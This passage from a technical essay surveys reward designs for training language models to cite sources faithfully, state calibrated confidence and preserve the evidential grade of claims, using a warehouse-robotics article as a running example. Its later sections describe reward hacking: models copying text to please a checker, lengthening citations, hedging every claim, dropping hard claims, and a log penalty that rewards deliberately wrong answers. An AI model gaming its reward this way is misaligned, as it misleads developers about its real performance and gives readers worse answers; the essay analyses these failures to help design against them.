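Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, found a reward that needs neither human labels nor a separate judge. They delete the cited text from the model's input and check whether the model would still write the same sentence. They also try giving the model only the cited text. If $r$ is the sentence, $E$ the cited text and $C$ the whole input, the reward is

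$$\log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C \text{ without } E)$$

Suppose a model cites claim 3 for "Robots cut picking errors by 40%". If that sentence has a probability of 0.02 given claim 3 alone and 0.0002 given the article without claim 3, the reward is ln(0.02/0.0002), or about 4.6. Citing the line about Northfield declining to comment would give a negative reward, because the 40% sentence is unlikely given that line alone but still likely given the rest of the article.

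The starting model had a citation F1 of 73.8. Choosing the best-scoring of ten possible citations for each sentence raised it to 77.5. Training the model to prefer those citations raised it to 77.9, and doing both raised it to 79.1. The reward depends on whether the cited text affects what the model writes, so it comes closer to measuring citation faithfulness than an ordinary support check does. But it compares citations for a sentence that is already written, so an unhedged sentence would get a better citation and remain unhedged.

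*DR Tulu* applies citation rewards to long research reports. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, describe an eight-billion-parameter model that searches the web and writes answers with citations. A model judge gives each claim 1, 0.5 or 0 for full, partial or no support from the cited text, and 1 or 0 for whether that text is relevant. The two scores combine into an F1 for the claim. A partly supported claim with a relevant citation gets

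$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 1}{0.5 + 1} = 0.67$$

The citation reward is then

$$R_{\text{cite}} = 0.6 \times \text{mean } F_1 + 0.4 \times \text{share of citations that resolve}$$

where a citation resolves if it points to a passage the model really retrieved. If an answer has two claims scoring 0.67 and 1.0, and all its citations resolve, the reward is 0.6 × 0.83 + 0.4 = 0.90.

The flat warehouse summary, with a link to the article after each claim, could score a perfect 1.0 because the article contains all four statements and all four links work. A stricter judge might count the three claims that lost their attributions as only partly supported. Those claims would then get F1 scores of 0.67 each, and the market figure would still get 1.0. The average F1 would be 0.75 and the reward would be 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 = 0.85, so naming every source would raise the reward by at most 0.15.

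That small gain shrinks when the citation reward is one part of a larger total. *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) follows *DR Tulu*'s general design and gives citation quality a weight of 0.2. With the same citation formula, the flat summary and the sourced one would differ by 0.03, which slightly better organisation could easily offset.

*DR Tulu*'s main reward might catch problems that its citation reward misses. For each question, a language model reads search results and several draft answers, then writes criteria for a judge to apply. One criterion could be "says that the 40% figure comes from the company selling the robots", but only if the model writing the criteria detects that problem. Reinforcement learning raised *DR Tulu*'s average on four research benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6, about level with OpenAI's Deep Research at 64.9. The gain comes from all the rewards together,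 so it doesn't show how much the citation reward contributed.

### Rewards for accurate confidence

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) used rewards to train a model to say how sure it is. The model writes a paragraph about a topic. A second model, playing the reader, sees the paragraph and a related question, and gives a probability to each possible answer. The reward is essentially the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. It is −0.22 if the reader gives the correct answer 80%, and −2.30 if the reader gives it only 10%, so a confident mistake lowers the reward more than an admission of doubt does.

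Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B this way on trivia questions. Its paragraphs contained phrases such as "I estimate with 75% confidence", and the probabilities readers took from them matched the facts much better than those they took from a version trained only to be correct. Its accuracy was similar or better. The improvement held when the readers were people, and it carried over to science questions and biographies.

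A simpler reward works for short answers. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. With $c$ equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

| | 90% confident | 10% confident |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| Wrong answer | −0.81 | −0.01 |

If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence of $q = p$, which gives an average reward of $p^2$. It therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its confidence accurately. Giving an obviously wrong answer with 0% confidence scores 0, which is worse than attempting an answer that has some chance of being right.

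A logarithmic penalty also rewards accurate confidence, but it has no upper limit and could teach the model to be wrong on purpose. With that penalty, an answer that has an even chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, earns an average of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining several paragraphs, and removed some of the needed paragraphs so that the correct answer would sometimes be uncertain. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.37 with an ordinary reward for correctness and 0.03 with the new reward. Accuracy was almost the same, at 63.0% and 62.1% respectively. On six other test sets, the gap was 0.40 before training, 0.46 after training with the ordinary reward and 0.21 after training with the new one.

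A model that is right 62% of the time could attach 62% confidence to every answer and have no gap between confidence and accuracy, but its confidence wouldn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Damani's model did only moderately better. On the training task, its confidence was higher for a correct answer than for a wrong one 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, aimed at something slightly different. They wanted the confidence a model states to match its internal confidence, whether or not the answer is right. They estimated internal confidence by sampling several answers and checking how well they agreed. The model gives a confidence for each sentence it writes, then predicts how many of those confidences match its internal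 ones. If $F$ is the share that really match, the accuracy of its prediction is

$$Z = 1 - (F_{\text{predicted}} - F)^2$$

When an answer's confidences match better than the group average, training multiplies that advantage by $1 + Z$. If 80% of the confidences match and the model predicted 60%, $Z$ is 0.96, so the advantage nearly doubles. A separate model then rewrites the confidences as hedges, such as "probably". The developers can change the wording for different readers without retraining.

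The table shows how well stated and internal confidence matched on average across ten test sets, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Model | Before | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Metacognitive feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.83 |

Rewriting the numbers as words barely changed the scores. For Qwen, ordinary reinforcement learning helped on the kind of question used in training but not on most others, while the version with feedback did well on all ten. Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a prompt designed to improve the match, scored 0.70.

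None of these methods trains a model to report how good a source is. Suppose the question is "By how much do Armature's robots cut picking errors?" and the answer marked correct is 40%. A model that answers "40%" with 99% confidence receives 0.9999 from Damani's reward, whether or not it mentions that Armature sells the robots. Liu's method would probably leave the answer without a hedge, because the model would give the same answer every time.

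### A reward for evidential grades

No published system appears to train a model directly to keep the different grades of claims within one document. The usual rewards for answering from documents, as *CTRL-RAG* (2026) describes them, combine the recall of required citations with the correctness of the answer. Some recent systems come closer:

- *GenProve* (2026) rewards a model for identifying the source sentence behind each sentence it writes, and for labelling the connection as quotation, compression or inference. "Robots cut picking errors by 40%" would presumably count as compression of claim 3, and so would a version that kept "Armature says".
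- *Veri-R1* (2025) rewards a verdict on a claim (supported, refuted or not enough information) and the choice of evidence for it.
- *ATTRICITE* (2026) rewards a model for finding the paper that a researcher originally cited for a passage.

*GenProve* would probably be the easiest to adapt, because its reward also compares the answer with a reference answer. If the reference answers kept their attributions, the reward would encourage the model to keep attributions too.

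Here is an illustration of a more direct reward. It uses the single levels from the warehouse table, numbered from 1 (very low) to 4 (high). Let $g$ be the right level for a claim and $h$ the level that the summary conveys. The score for the claim is

$$s = \begin{cases} 1 - (h - g) & \text{if } h \ge g \\ 1 - 0.5\,(g - h) & \text{if } h < g \end{cases}$$

The right level earns 1 point. Making a claim sound one level stronger than it is loses 1 point, and making it sound one level weaker loses 0.5. To find $h$, a developer could use Band's idea of a simulated reader, who sees only the summary and judges how well supported each claim seems. The calculation below compares the flat summary with the 42-word version that names its sources, assuming that this reader judges flat statements to be well supported.

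| Claim | Right level | Flat summary conveys | Score | Sourced summary conveys | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries fell 8% | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Northfield will close three warehouses | 3 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Robots cut picking errors by 40% | 3 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Robotics is a $30 billion market | 1 | 4 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | | −0.25 | | 1 |

The market figure does the most damage to the flat summary, though it gets full marks from a citation check.

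The two penalties also determine how probable the higher of two neighbouring levels must be before a model should choose it. If the higher level is right with probability $p$, the expected penalty is $1 - p$ for choosing it and $0.5p$ for choosing the lower one, so the model should choose the higher level only when $p$ is above two-thirds. The threshold would be one half if the penalties were equal, and three-quarters if the penalty for overstating were three times the penalty for understating. A developer can therefore choose the threshold first and work out the penalties from it.

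Because the leak and the sales figure have the same level, a summary that attributed the 40% to "two unnamed people" could get full marks. A better version would give credit for a claim only if the simulated reader could also identify its source and say whether that source has a stake in it. It would also apply each claim's score only to the sentence making that claim, as Huang does, so that one good attribution doesn't reinforce three nearby claims stated as plain fact.

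### Over-hedging

If the flat summary added "may" to all four claims, and readers took "may" as a sign of low support, the scores would be 0 for the injuries, 0.5 for the closures, 0.5 for the robots and 0 for the market. The average would be 0.25, compared with −0.25 for the original flat summary, though readers would learn no more about who made each claim. If overstating and understating both lowered the score by 1 per level, the two summaries would tie at −0.25. So the larger penalty for overstating also increases the incentive to hedge every claim.

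The sourced summary still scores much higher, but a model has to recognise the grades before it can write one. A model that couldn't tell the four claims apart would score best by making them all sound moderate, for an average of 0.375, and training might stop improving it there. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about phrases like "I'm not certain", which a model can learn to add without knowing when they apply. The prompts that made models distrust valid statistics along with impossible ones had much the same effect.

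*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, has a penalty for this. Captioning models can avoid mistakes by writing "possibly a chair" or "a chair or a stool". The method counts such phrases, allows a few for free depending on the caption's length, and multiplies the reward:

$$R_{\text{new}} = R \times e^{-c\,\max(0,\; n_{\text{hedges}} - n_{\text{free}})}$$

If $c$ is 0.2 and one hedge is free (values chosen here for illustration), the four uses of "may" would multiply the reward by $e^{-0.6}$, or 0.55, lowering the summary's score from 0.25 to 0.14.

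However, the formula doesn't work with the grade reward as it stands, because that reward can be negative, whereas *ClaimDiff-RL*'s rewards run from 0 to 1. Multiplying a reward of −0.25 by 0.55 raises it to −0.14, so a bad summary would earn a higher reward by adding hedges. Rescaling the grade rewards to run from 0 to 1, or subtracting the penalty instead of multiplying by it, would fix this.

Penalizing hedges by count also works better for images than for documents. A clear photograph usually shows how many chairs there are, but a radiology report may correctly use "possible" five times, and a faithful summary would lose points for repeating it. The penalty should count only hedges that the source doesn't justify. *ClaimDiff-RL*'s judge already does something similar by marking a hedge as an error when the image supports a definite statement.

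### Pleasing the judge

A model can also raise its reward by exploiting the program that scores it. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) shows how this happens with rewards for supported sentences. The reward's checker marked models' own sentences as unsupported 3.2 to 3.7 times as often as copied ones. Copying was therefore an easy way to raise the score, and the trained models used it. Every standard method raised the reward, but two model judges that compared whole answers did not prefer any method's answers to the untrained model's. Rewarding only sentences that the model wrote itself produced answers that the judges rated above those from the standard methods and about level with the untrained model's. *DR Tulu* adds criteria that penalise copying when it appears during training.

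A model rewarded for preserving evidential grades could score well by copying. "Armature, which sells robots, says they cut picking errors by 40%" keeps its grade when copied word for word, so a model could paste five sentences from the article without summarising it. Using a stock phrase would be worse. If the judge mainly looked for attributions, a model could write "according to the article" before every claim, which names a source but hides that the 40% figure came from Armature.

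More training can make such problems worse. In *SelfCite*, the chosen citations tended to be slightly longer than the rejected ones, so a model could learn to cite more text instead of better text. On one question set, training without correcting for this difference lowered citation F1 from 64.1 to 60.5. When Chuang and colleagues padded the shorter rejected citations with random nearby sentences, F1 rose to 71.5. But even with the padding, using 8,000 training examples instead of 2,000 lowered F1 to 64.4 and made the citations almost twice as long.

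A rising reward is therefore weak evidence that answers have improved. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) trains a judge that gives exactly the right verdict on 83.9% of its test cases, then uses it to train another model. The paper describes the resulting reward curve as showing "the policy fitting the reward model", where the policy is the model being trained. Because the judge is wrong on about one case in six, the policy can earn higher rewards by exploiting the judge's mistakes. A developer should have people measure grade retention, or at least use a judge that was not part of the training.

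### Dropping hard claims

The safest way for a model to avoid misgrading the Northfield leak is to leave it out, and models do learn this sort of caution. When Huang and colleagues removed the reward for including the right facts and kept only the citation rewards, the model gave 12.6% of the expected answers on questions with many answers, down from 17.5%. In *ClaimDiff-RL*, rewarding captions with one overall score made them much shorter, with fewer invented details but more missing ones. Models can also avoid errors by being vague. Band and colleagues attribute part of their models' accuracy on biographies to a larger share of less precise claims, which are easier to get right.

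Like grade retention, the illustrative reward does not count omitted claims, so a summary with only the injury count would score a perfect 1.0. If omitted claims counted as 0, that summary would score 0.25, but summaries would also lose points for leaving out the $30 billion market figure, even though omitting it is often right. A developer could instead list the claims that every summary must cover and score any others only if they appear. With the injuries, the closures and the robots on that list, the 29-word version without the market figure would score 1.0, a summary of the injuries alone would score 0.33, and the flat summary would still score −0.25.
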